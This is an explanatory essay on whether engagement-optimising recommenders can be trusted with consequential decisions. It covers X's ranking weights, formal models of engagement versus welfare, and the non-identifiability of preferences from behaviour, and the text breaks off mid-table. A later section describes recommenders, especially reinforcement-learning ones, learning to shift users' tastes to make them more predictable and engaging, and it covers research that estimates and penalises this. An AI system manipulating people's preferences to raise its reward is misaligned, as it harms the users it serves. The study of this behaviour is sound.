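# Can Recommender Algorithms That Predict Behaviour Without Understanding Motives Be Trusted with Consequential Decisions?

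## What a recommender predicts and what it leaves out

A recommender algorithm, or recommender, is a system that scores many options for a person and shows or selects the highest-scoring ones. Recommenders order the posts in social media feeds, pick the next video, suggest products and match people with job adverts. Most of them use a record of what people clicked, watched, bought or skipped to estimate what each person is likely to do next. They usually do not represent the person's motive, meaning the reason for acting, such as enjoyment, fear, habit or need. That omission matters little when the choice is between two films. But employers, hospitals and courts use the same kind of prediction to help decide who gets an interview, who gets extra care and who waits for trial in jail, and it is much less obvious that an accurate forecast of behaviour is enough for those decisions.

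### From logged behaviour to a ranked list

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so its recommender is a convenient example. The company records what each user likes, replies to, lingers on or blocks. When someone opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined the 2025 code, which gathers about 1,700 candidates. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe.

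A trained model then takes the user's history together with each remaining post and outputs a probability for every action the user might take. (Training means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its probabilities match what users in the log went on to do.) The documentation that X (2026) released in May lists fifteen such actions. Liking, replying and following the author are among them, and so are muting, blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

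score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A few adjustments follow, such as marking down a fourth post by the same author, and then the advertisements go in.

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that predicting the probability of a reaction is a forecasting task, while choosing its weight is a judgment by the platform about how much the reaction should count. Logs can be used to prove a forecast wrong, but not to prove that a reply is worth ten likes. X's 2023 code gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5; the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned blog post on the August code, also lists 20 for copying a link and −234 for reporting a post. The −234 is multiplied by the predicted chance that one particular viewer will report the post, which is normally tiny, so it does not mean that one report cancels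 out 468 likes.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A man with a sore back opens a video app, which has two videos to rank. Video A demonstrates stretches, and Video B warns that back pain can be an early sign of cancer.

| Predicted action | Weight | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Shares it | 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Taps "not interested" | −20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
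| **Score** | | **0.40** | **0.50** |

Video B scores 0.60 + 0.30 − 0.40 = 0.50 and ranks first. If the company doubles the penalty for "not interested" to −40, video A drops to 0.20 and video B to 0.10, so video A ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed. What the man sees first therefore depends partly on the weights the company chose for all its users, as well as on the predictions about him.

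*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that people in the field call this kind of ranking "optimizing for engagement". Engagement is measured use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, likes and session length. According to the review, engineers choose these signals because they indicate value to the user, but accept that the match will never be complete.

### One action, several motives

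Even if the forecast for video B is perfect, and 60 of every 100 people with a history like this man's do watch it to the end, it does not explain why they watch. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, observes that someone may finish a video from enjoyment, from fear or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone does not reliably separate these reasons. Trattner also gives the example of a person who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. Every prediction during those two weeks could be right, but after the results turn out to be reassuring and both friends move on, the feed may go on showing content about the disease.

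Other actions are just as ambiguous. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) describe users who reply out of anger, click only to find out more, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Li and Gao class replies as slow, thoughtful engagement, because replying takes reading and composing, and they propose holding back posts that are unlikely to draw any replies. Milli and colleagues instead treat a reply as the standard example of engagement without approval. Both descriptions fit many real replies, so giving every reply the same weight is a problem.

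There is some evidence that the ambiguity matters in practice. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a questionnaire about their values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in that user's "For You" feed than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging with posts out of anger as well as agreement, and to the platform treating both as demand for more. The questionnaire measured users' values but not why they clicked on particular posts, so the role of anger is a plausible inference.

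A person's motive can also change what would help them. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who has a chatbot do her homework. An assistant that works from her behaviour alone will offer to do the next assignment too. If she uses the chatbot because other commitments have taken up her study time, and she wants to learn the subject, a better assistant would set aside study time in her calendar.

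Behavioural inference, which means drawing conclusions about a person only from what that person or similar people did, can still be a useful guide to motives. Different motives often lead to different next steps. The frightened viewer may search for symptoms at three in the morning, while the sceptic may open a fact-checking site. If their later actions differ, a good predictor will end up treating the two viewers differently without any concept of fear or doubt. The difficulty arises only when different motives produce the same logged behaviour but call for different treatment. How often that happens is partly a mathematical question that formal models of engagement and welfare address.

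### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) named the difficulty and illustrated it with a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders something new that the owner likes. But the owner cannot resist Doritos, and so had kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the Doritos always disappear, so it orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more Doritos than they want to.

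The pantry is excellent at forecasting what its owner will eat, but its maker promised that it would learn the owner's *preferences*. That is an inversion problem: the goal is to learn a mental state that nobody measures directly, so the builders have to infer it from behaviour. Kleinberg et al. compare the task to sonar. A submarine crew measures only how long a sound takes to return, and needs the physics of sound in water to convert that time into a distance. Inferring preferences from behaviour would similarly require a theory of how habit, fatigue and weak self-control lead people to act against what they want. A longer record of the owner eating Doritos improves the forecast of how often they will eat them, but doesn't show whether they regret it.

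Whether a task is an inversion problem depends on its purpose. If the maker only wanted people to eat more, the pantry would work as intended. The problem arises from relying on revealed preference, the economist's habit of inferring preferences from choices on the assumption that people choose what they want. Kleinberg et al. care about something closer to a reflective preference, which is what a person would choose after deliberation, with adequate information and self-control.

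Kleinberg et al. concede that true preferences may be impossible to measure, so a sceptic could object that critics are judging recommenders by a standard no one can check. They reply that even a partial inversion from behaviour to preferences is useful. In web search, for example, people click on results near the top of the page even when better answers are further down. Eye-tracking studies measured this position bias, and engineers then built ranking methods that allow for it without needing a full picture of the searcher's mind.

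People's acts can differ from their wishes for reasons other than self-control. Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook in which the algorithm that ranks friends' posts placed Black friends' posts lower for white users in the United States, and the reverse for Black users. A second audit found that it placed Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users in India. When asked directly, users valued both groups' posts about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more slowly, did not show the pattern. Kleinberg et al. conclude that the ranking had picked up quick, automatic reactions that users would not endorse. The two Facebook products differ in more ways than speed, but bias also seemed to grow in a laboratory experiment when participants had to choose under time pressure.

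### An old complaint within the field

Recommender researchers were criticising their own work in this way well before the criticism had a name. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, presented at the field's main conference, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) called behaviorism the "currently-dominant paradigm", borrowing the word from the school of psychology that studied observable behaviour and set inner states aside. They meant that developers preferred clicks to ratings, judged new designs by what users did and rarely asked what users thought, and ignored what people said they wanted whenever it disagreed with what they did. One of their examples came from a talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's key measure was whether subscribers watched films, and it could not distinguish a subscriber who was getting value from one who was addicted.

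Ekstrand and Willemsen would keep using behavioural data, which they grant is plentiful and very good at predicting what users will do. They quote Xavier Amatriain, a researcher with Netflix experience, who found such signals better than explicit ratings "almost always". They are interested in the remaining cases. When someone says one thing and does another, they see two possible explanations, and the log looks the same under both. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case following the behaviour gives good recommendations. Or the person may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case following it entrenches the behaviour.

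Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, makes the same complaint about systems that have become far better at prediction. Lerman argues that researchers should measure behaviour, preference and value separately, because quick emotional reactions are the easiest to predict and the least likely to reflect a considered view. If that is right, better prediction alone will not close the gap. Lerman also links the gap to polarization and teenagers' mental health, a much larger claim, but acknowledges that researchers still dispute the causal effect on mental health.

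### Two meanings of "understanding reasons"

People who complain that an algorithm decides "without understanding reasons" conflate two problems. The system may not understand why a person acted, and the person may not be able to find out why the system decided as it did. Most laws and transparency campaigns address the second problem. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language.

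Even giving outsiders access to a recommender is hard. Bekavac and Mayer traced X's 2025 code release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect, and became harder after X built its language model Grok into them. In August 2026, X released more, including the parameters that weight each signal, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

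If X filled every gap, the man with the sore back could learn that video B came first because the model gave him a 60 per cent chance of finishing it and a 3 per cent chance of sharing it, and he could check the calculation himself. That explanation would be true and complete, but it would not show whether he was curious or terrified. Conversely, a nurse may see at once that a patient is asking about side effects out of fear, but be unable to explain how she could tell.

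### From feeds to consequential decisions

The same process of logging, predicting, scoring and sorting can be used for more than videos. A job board can log which adverts people open, predict who will apply for what, and use those predictions to rank vacancies. A health insurer can predict how much treatment each patient will use and offer a care coordinator to those with the highest predictions. A court can use records of missed hearings to score a defendant's risk of missing the next one. The insurer and the court use the process to rank people instead of options, and those people may never see the ranking.

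A recommender's predictions also leave out motives. A patient may use little treatment because she is healthy or because she has no way to get to the clinic. A defendant may have missed a hearing because he was fleeing or because his child was ill. The reason may add little to a forecast of whether he will turn up next time, but it matters a great deal to how the court should respond, since a lift or a text message can help a defendant who wants to attend but not one who intends to flee.

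Other systems predict the behaviour of experts. Kleinberg et al. list essay grading, college admissions, résumé screening, legal decisions and medical diagnosis. Developers typically train an X-ray reader on what radiologists said about earlier X-rays, although they want the radiologists' considered judgment. The two can differ when radiologists are tired. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. A system that predicts the diagnosis will reproduce the effects of tiredness along with the skill, and Kleinberg et al. know of no medical algorithm that corrects for tiredness. They also admit that they lack the direct evidence of harm here that they have for feeds. Their suggestion that inversion problems may outnumber pure prediction problems is based on how easily they could think of examples, not on a count.

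A consequential decision materially affects someone's work, liberty, health, money or access to services. The order of two videos rarely has such an effect, but the order of two hundred vacancies might if the job-seeker never reaches the page with the suitable one. Consequential decisions nearly always rely on a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the decision should serve. For example, applications may be used as a proxy for a good job, or treatment received as a proxy for treatment needed.

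Trusting a recommender with a consequential decision means relying on it with justification. Neither users' confidence nor accuracy on the proxy alone justifies that reliance. It also depends on whether the system serves people better or worse than whoever or whatever would otherwise decide. For a feed, the alternative may be a chronological list, which Kleinberg et al. consider cumbersome and not very helpful. For an X-ray, it may be a radiologist at the end of a long shift. In court, it may be a judge who sees a defendant for a few minutes and, like the recommender, may never learn why he missed his last hearing.

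## What formal models say behaviour can reveal about motives

The smart pantry kept a perfect record of what its owner ate but could not detect the owner's regret. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns that idea into a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it separates the facts about a person that a log contains from those it leaves out.

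### Two selves and one session length

In the model, two selves share control of the user. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and would like to leave once it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, but it reacts faster. If an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item automatically and the reflective self gets no say. Four numbers describe the situation:

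- *p* is the chance that an item sets off this automatic "one more", a quality that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call moreishness.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.

A session then has two stretches. While real interest lasts, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this goes on for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the content is worth nothing to the user, who loses *W* with every further item until one of them fails to trigger the impulse. This tail lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the two stretches together gives:

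expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows roughly how a visit will end. If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both quantities drop to zero.

Suppose *W* is 1 and the platform starts with content for which *v* is 1.5, *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0. The table compares that starting point with four changes the platform might make.

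| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 5/7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6 | 3.5 |

Three of the changes produce a session of six items. A company that measures only session length would record the same 20 per cent improvement each time, although the user is worse off in one case and better off in the other two.

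Moreishness alone cannot extend the session beyond 7.5 items here, because the user quits if *p* goes any higher. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with a welfare of exactly zero. An engineer who kept raising *p* would see engagement rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this sudden exit to going "cold turkey", and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

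Moreishness is not always bad, though. The last row of the table comes from a case in which it rises with quality, as it might with a gripping, well-made series. If each increase in *p* raises *v* by 0.8 times as much, welfare climbs until *p* reaches 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.86 and the session is about 11 items long. Engagement is a good guide to welfare only up to the peak, and session length alone does not show where the peak is.

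### Why good intentions are not enough

The platform in this model has no advertisers and is designed only to make its users better off, but it goes wrong because it observes session length instead of welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take the bowl away. A browser plug-in built to re-rank the feed for users' benefit would make the same mistake if it learned from the same data. The profit motive may still be a large part of what is wrong with real platforms, but removing it would not supply the missing information about users' welfare.

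The model also supports relying on engagement when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Maximising engagement then comes close to maximising welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues call such content "salad" and put a limit on the welfare lost. Suppose that *p* never exceeds 0.05, that every *v* lies within 0.05 of 1.5, and that the best session for the user is five items long. Maximising engagement then lowers the user's welfare by at most about 0.58, out of a possible 2.5 or so. But a platform can't tell from a log of session lengths whether its content is salad.

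Engagement can also mislead when nobody has a self-control problem. With *p* at zero, content with a *q* of 0.9 and a *v* of 1.2 keeps people for ten items but gives them a welfare of only 2, less than they got from five items at the starting point. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. A job-seeker who reads forty mediocre adverts because the suitable one is far down the list is in a similar position, and the job board would record high engagement.

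Other behaviour, such as whether people visit at all, can help to tell these cases apart. Suppose that users differ in *W*, the value of their time elsewhere. With the moreish six-item content in the table, anyone whose *W* is above 1.25 stays away. With the content that is interesting for longer, everyone with a *W* up to 1.5 still comes. Sessions are equally long in both cases, but the first platform has fewer visitors. An experiment that lengthens sessions while driving some people off is therefore a warning sign.

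Users' responses to design changes can also reveal motives. If many users leave immediately when a platform suggests a break, their reflective selves had probably wanted to stop some time earlier. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than sessions of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. These conclusions depend on a prior belief about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that this belief cannot come from the data alone.

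The modellers also assume that users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them and that their tastes never change, so the model leaves out recommendations that alter what people want. They chose to treat the reflective self's view as the person's real view. Most people would probably accept that choice for potato chips, but no amount of data on chip-eating could have settled it.

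### Many preferences behind one act

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked how much behaviour would reveal without any decision of that kind. They split a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's biases, habits and mistakes. Behaviour is the result of applying the planner to the reward function, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

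One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has strong cards, Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice must call his bet or fold. She calls. At least three planner-reward pairs fit:

| Pair | What Alice wants | How she turns it into action |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To call | She does what she most wants |
| Anti-rational | Not to call | She does what she least wants |
| Hard-wired | Nothing | She calls regardless of what she wants |

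The same trick works for everything else Alice does. If we give one point to her action in every situation and none to the alternatives, she counts as a perfectly rational person who wanted to do exactly what she did. If we reverse both the scores and the planner, the same actions make her a person who gets everything wrong.

These pairs are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann also give two believable ones. Alice may want money and be relying on the odds, which make Bob's hand probably weaker than hers. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, so an assistant that helped Alice win money would be working against her if she wanted Bob to win.

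A longer record of Alice's behaviour would not settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer perfect knowledge of what she would do in every possible situation, and all three pairs in the table still fit, because they predict the same action in each one. Evidence can favour one explanation over another only when the two predict different things. An observer could separate the two believable stories by watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards, but only by already assuming that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

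The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with a joke theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute this theory without also refuting general relativity. The choice between them hardly matters to engineers, who would get the same answers from either, but it matters a lot with preferences, because two explanations that predict the same behaviour can call for opposite kinds of help. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning but might prefer to drink less. A machine could treat the coffee as a mistake, but by the same reasoning it could treat the person's not having tried heroin as a mistake, since people who have tried heroin tend to act as though they want it.

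Scientists dismiss the angels because general relativity is simpler without them. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising result is that simplicity does not help identify preferences. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate it. Any pair that fits Alice must reproduce all her behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three absurd pairs are very close to that minimum because each adds only a few lines of code to the description.

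A realistic pair of planner and reward function has to contain more detail than an absurd one, because the planner must describe every bias. For instance, psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for things, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner would have to specify how strong the effect is for each product and each person. A rule that prefers short explanations will therefore tend to pick an absurd pair. It also can't distinguish a want from its opposite, since reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the length.

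Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic pair is longer, but they do not prove it. "Realistic" has no formal definition, and the lengths depend somewhat on the programming language. These caveats do not apply to the basic result that many pairs fit the same behaviour, which has a one-line proof.

The theorem's imaginary observer predicts Alice perfectly, so the theorem limits only the step from a forecast to a conclusion about what she wants. The same limit applies to people. A nurse who can see that a patient is frightened is relying on more than the patient's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

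Asking people about their motives also requires assumptions. Answering a questionnaire is itself behaviour, and giving the answer more weight than a click is an assumption, though it may well be a sensible one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning about motives from behaviour, but it means that a system's builders must use some psychological assumptions to interpret the data.

### How search engines corrected for position

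Search results get extra clicks just for being near the top, an effect called position bias. Without a correction, a ranking that learned from clicks would keep favouring whatever it had already put on top. To correct for this, engineers need only estimate how likely people are to look at each position and divide by that probability when they count clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) set out a general correction, and *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) applied the approach to eBay.

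Suppose a result in first place gets 300 clicks from 1,000 searches, while another in fifth place gets 100. If everyone looks at the first result but only a quarter of people look at the fifth, dividing each count by the share of people who look gives 300 and 400, so the fifth result should move up. Engineers can estimate that share by shuffling some results at random. If the same result draws four times as many clicks in first place as in fifth, the difference must come from the position, because the result hasn't changed.

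The 2016 method substantially improved the results of a working search engine, and it tolerated errors in the estimated probabilities.

Motives are harder to correct for than position, because engineers can move a result from first place to fifth but cannot show the same person the same video once with the fear and once without it. A randomly timed break comes closest, since it interrupts the impulse without changing the content. The correction for position also assumes that people who notice a result click on it because it is relevant. If a misleading headline tempted everyone who saw it, the correction would treat their clicks as evidence of relevance, and would promote the headline if it started in fifth place.

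### Comparing quick signals, slow signals and surveys

A log usually records several kinds of action, some more deliberate than others. Clicking can be almost automatic, while reading an article to the end usually takes more thought. Kleinberg et al., in *The Inversion Problem*, propose comparing quick actions with slower ones. Where they agree, the platform can probably take behaviour at face value. Where they diverge, as when people constantly click on a type of post but rarely finish reading it, people are probably reacting automatically and the platform should be more careful. Engineers could judge how automatic an action is with measures that psychologists have already validated.

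People do more of the things they can do quickly, so Lerman argues that high-volume signals mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions. A platform that adds more data will therefore tend to learn more about impulses. It could give extra weight to slower signals, but Kleinberg et al. warn that less biased signals are still biased. Suppose bias against friends from another group shrinks as people take longer to decide. The platform can measure how far it has shrunk for the slowest action on record. Estimating what people would choose with full deliberation means extending that trend beyond the data, which requires a theory of its shape. Kleinberg et al. say that psychology mostly lacks theories precise enough for this. Existing theories usually predict that haste increases stereotyping, but not by how much.

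Surveys offer a more direct check. In the two-selves model, a platform could ask people how long they want to stay. If they want five items and consume six, the extra item implies that *p* is 0.5, which distinguishes the moreish content in the table from the content that is interesting for longer. Platforms should not aim to remove every unwanted item, because a person who never opens the app consumes none. In the last row of the table, the user consumes one unwanted item per session but is better off than in any other row.

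Satisfaction scores can serve a similar purpose. Kleinberg and colleagues work out how satisfaction should vary with session length. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the platform could consider helping people to stop.

Kleinberg et al. suggest surveying only a small sample of people, learning how behaviour relates to regret for different groups of people and products, and applying the results to the full log. They imagine a survey in which 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes hardly mind. The pantry could then treat the two groups differently without surveying every owner. Meta's survey model, described in a later section, is a commercial example of this method. The method assumes that the relationship between behaviour and regret stays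 stable. It also assumes that people in the same group have similar regrets, so a 50-year-old who eats Doritos without regret would still get fewer of them.

### Measuring value from one trusted button

Milli and colleagues built assumptions of this kind into a system at Twitter, using three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets. They treated whether a user valued a notification as a yes-or-no variable that nobody could observe. To connect it to the log, they chose pressing "See less often" on a notification as an anchor, assuming that nobody who did so had valued that notification. They rejected the "favourite" button as a positive anchor, because people also used it to bookmark tweets or to end a conversation politely.

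They then drew a diagram of which actions influence which others. For example, someone must open a tweet before replying to it. They used the anchor, the diagram and the log to calculate how strongly each action indicates value. They also needed starting assumptions, so they set the initial probability of value at 0.5 and assumed that half of the notifications chosen by the algorithm were valuable and none of those sent at random were.

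The results depended heavily on which diagram was used. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given one action, under three versions of the diagram.

| Action | All actions independent, given value | Links from clicking and opening to "See less often" left out | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched the video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
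| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

In the middle version, lingering over a tweet counts as evidence against valuing it. Milli and colleagues traced this to users often opening a notification before pressing "See less often". They didn't have to open it, and presumably did so to find out what it was. If the diagram doesn't link the two actions, opening counts as a sign of dislike. Adding two arrows reversed the conclusion, using the same log. This is a small-scale example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and in this case a modest, believable assumption about why people click was enough to give sensible answers.

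The full diagram also captured distinctions that a fixed set of weights would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value (0.906) if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen. It was weaker evidence (0.641) if the user was already in the app when they clicked the notification, since the notification probably hadn't caused the stay.

However, the evidence shows only that the estimates are "sensible". Milli and colleagues checked whether the numbers matched their expectations, such as a reply indicating more value than a click. They discuss comparing the estimates with survey answers but did not do so in this study. The figure of 0.932 for replies deserves some suspicion, because they warn that people reply out of anger. An angry person may reply at length and never press "See less often", and a measure anchored on that button would have difficulty detecting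 the anger.

### Using ratings to separate value from temptation

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) assumes instead that people think harder when they rate something than when they choose it. In its model, every item has two scores for each person. Enrichment is what the person really gets out of the item, and temptation is its immediate pull. A weighted average of the two determines what the person chooses, and another, with more weight on enrichment, determines the rating. An item that people choose more eagerly than their ratings suggest must therefore be tempting.

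Recommending the most enriching item doesn't work, because people may not choose it. One of the three rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A recommender should therefore consider what the person will do if they reject the recommendation. An example with invented scores shows how this works for someone who gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75 when choosing.

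| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long historical film | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 5 | 5.25 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Elsewhere: scrolling through bad news | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Elsewhere: revising for an exam | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

If the student would otherwise scroll through bad news, recommending the film fails, because the student scrolls anyway and gets 1. Recommending the science show works better, because the student watches it and gets 6. If the student would otherwise revise, recommending the science show does harm, because it replaces something worth 9. It is then better to recommend the film, which the student will ignore, or nothing at all. Adding the cat videos to the list makes the outcome worse in both cases, because the student will choose them and get 2. In a standard model, an extra option can't make people worse off,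 because they can decline it.

Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full knowledge of these scores, the best strategy is to recommend whatever gives the highest expected enrichment in each round, taking into account what the person may do off the platform. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, their method beat rankings based on clicks, ratings, enrichment or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the scores from past data. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by ratings when the alternatives off the platform were more tempting and less enriching, because it at least kept people away from them. This is a point in favour of following behaviour, since a tempting recommendation can do some good if it replaces something worse.

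The researchers also used 32 million real ratings from the film-rating site MovieLens. Because the site doesn't record which recommendations people turned down, they assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings and simulated users' choices with the resulting model. The test shows that the method works if people behave as the model describes, but not whether people actually behave that way.

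The model assumes that ratings lean further towards enrichment than choices do, and only this assumption determines which motive is labelled "enrichment" and which "temptation". Swapping the labels throughout the model, along with their weights, leaves the predicted choices and ratings unchanged. If people rated films to look sophisticated and chose the ones they truly valued, the fitted model would label the two motives backwards and fit the data just as well. The assumption is plausible for films, and a platform could test it by interviewing people, but collecting more clicks and ratings would not reveal the error.

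### Letting people signal what they want

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what users themselves can do if they know that the algorithm learns from them. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also likes a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. She can skip the singer's songs each time they come on, giving up some pleasure now in the hope that the algorithm learns to recommend better music later.

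Suppose a calm track is worth 10 to her, one of the singer's songs is worth 8, and listeners with her tastes are too rare to change what the algorithm plays by default. According to Shirali's formula, skipping the song is better for her only if she looks more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If she is less patient, she listens, and the log shows the same behaviour as it would for a fan. She needs more patience when the two are closer in value. If the singer's songs were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten recommendations ahead.

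A button that lets her register disinterest with a little extra effort makes this easier. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5 and the singer holds her attention for twice as long as calm music does, the requirement falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25. The extra effort is useful because it lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without refusing every song. The result assumes that she knows what each track is worth to her and that the algorithm correctly models its users' strategies, so real listeners would probably find it harder. Still, a platform that offers such a button and gives it real weight can learn things that it could not learn from any amount of passive observation.

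People facing a consequential decision often cannot show their motives through their behaviour. When a defendant misses a hearing, the absence looks the same whether he forgot or fled. A court could send reminders to a random half of defendants. If those defendants attended more often than the rest, the court could estimate how many absences reminders prevent and justify sending them to everyone. To learn why a particular defendant was absent, it would still have to ask him and decide whether to believe his answer.

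## Models and tests of systems that change the people they predict

Most of the models in the previous section treat a person's wants as fixed and are used to study how much behaviour reveals about them. But a recommender also selects what people see, which can change what they want. This change is called a preference shift. When it happens, forecasts can become more accurate because the person has changed, even if the system understands the person no better.

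### Why predictable people are worth more

Researchers often assume that the chance of a person picking an item is proportional to e^(β × value), where β describes how consistently the person follows their own tastes. If a viewer chooses between two videos, one worth 1 to her and the other worth 0, she picks the better one 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when β is 4. A system that always predicts she will pick the better video therefore becomes 25 percentage points more accurate if something raises her β from 1 to 4, even though the system has learned nothing new about her.

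The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommenders have an incentive to bring such changes about. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) restates his argument that a recommender gets better at predicting its users by making them more predictable. A "myopic" recommender picks whatever will get the best reaction now. Some companies instead use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to more reward, and they reward total engagement over a long period. If nudging people towards one kind of content makes next month's clicks more reliable, training will strengthen the nudge, even if nobody at the company intends it.

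A recommender system can also gain by shifting users' tastes towards ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) gives two reasons: a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones.

### Simulating a user whose preferences move

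Carroll and colleagues wanted to estimate the shift a recommender would cause before anyone deployed it. Checking such an estimate requires knowing people's true preferences, so they simulated users. Each user's taste is a direction, like a compass bearing, and an item engages the user more the closer its direction is to that taste. At each step the user sees a selection of items and chooses one by the formula above, and then the user's taste adjusts. Under the adjustment rule, which comes from an economic theory, users drift towards tastes that suit what they expect to see, while keeping some of their current taste. All users started with tastes near 130°. Carroll and colleagues made choices more consistent for tastes around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving users there.

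The method itself has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on 7,500 recorded histories, which contain only what users saw and what they chose. The network learns to infer a user's current preferences and how they move.
2. Let the network imagine a user's next choice under a new recommender, add that choice to the history, and repeat. This gives an estimate of where the user's preferences would end up.
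3. Compare the result with a baseline. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning the preferences the user would have developed if the recommender had shown items at random. The test is whether the items chosen under the new recommender would also have appealed to the person the user would otherwise have been.
4. Retrain the recommender to maximise engagement as judged by the current, initial and natural preferences together, with equal weight on each. A recommender that wins clicks only by changing people now loses points.

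The table shows the results when Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders directly on the simulated users, without using the network's estimates. Higher numbers are better.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
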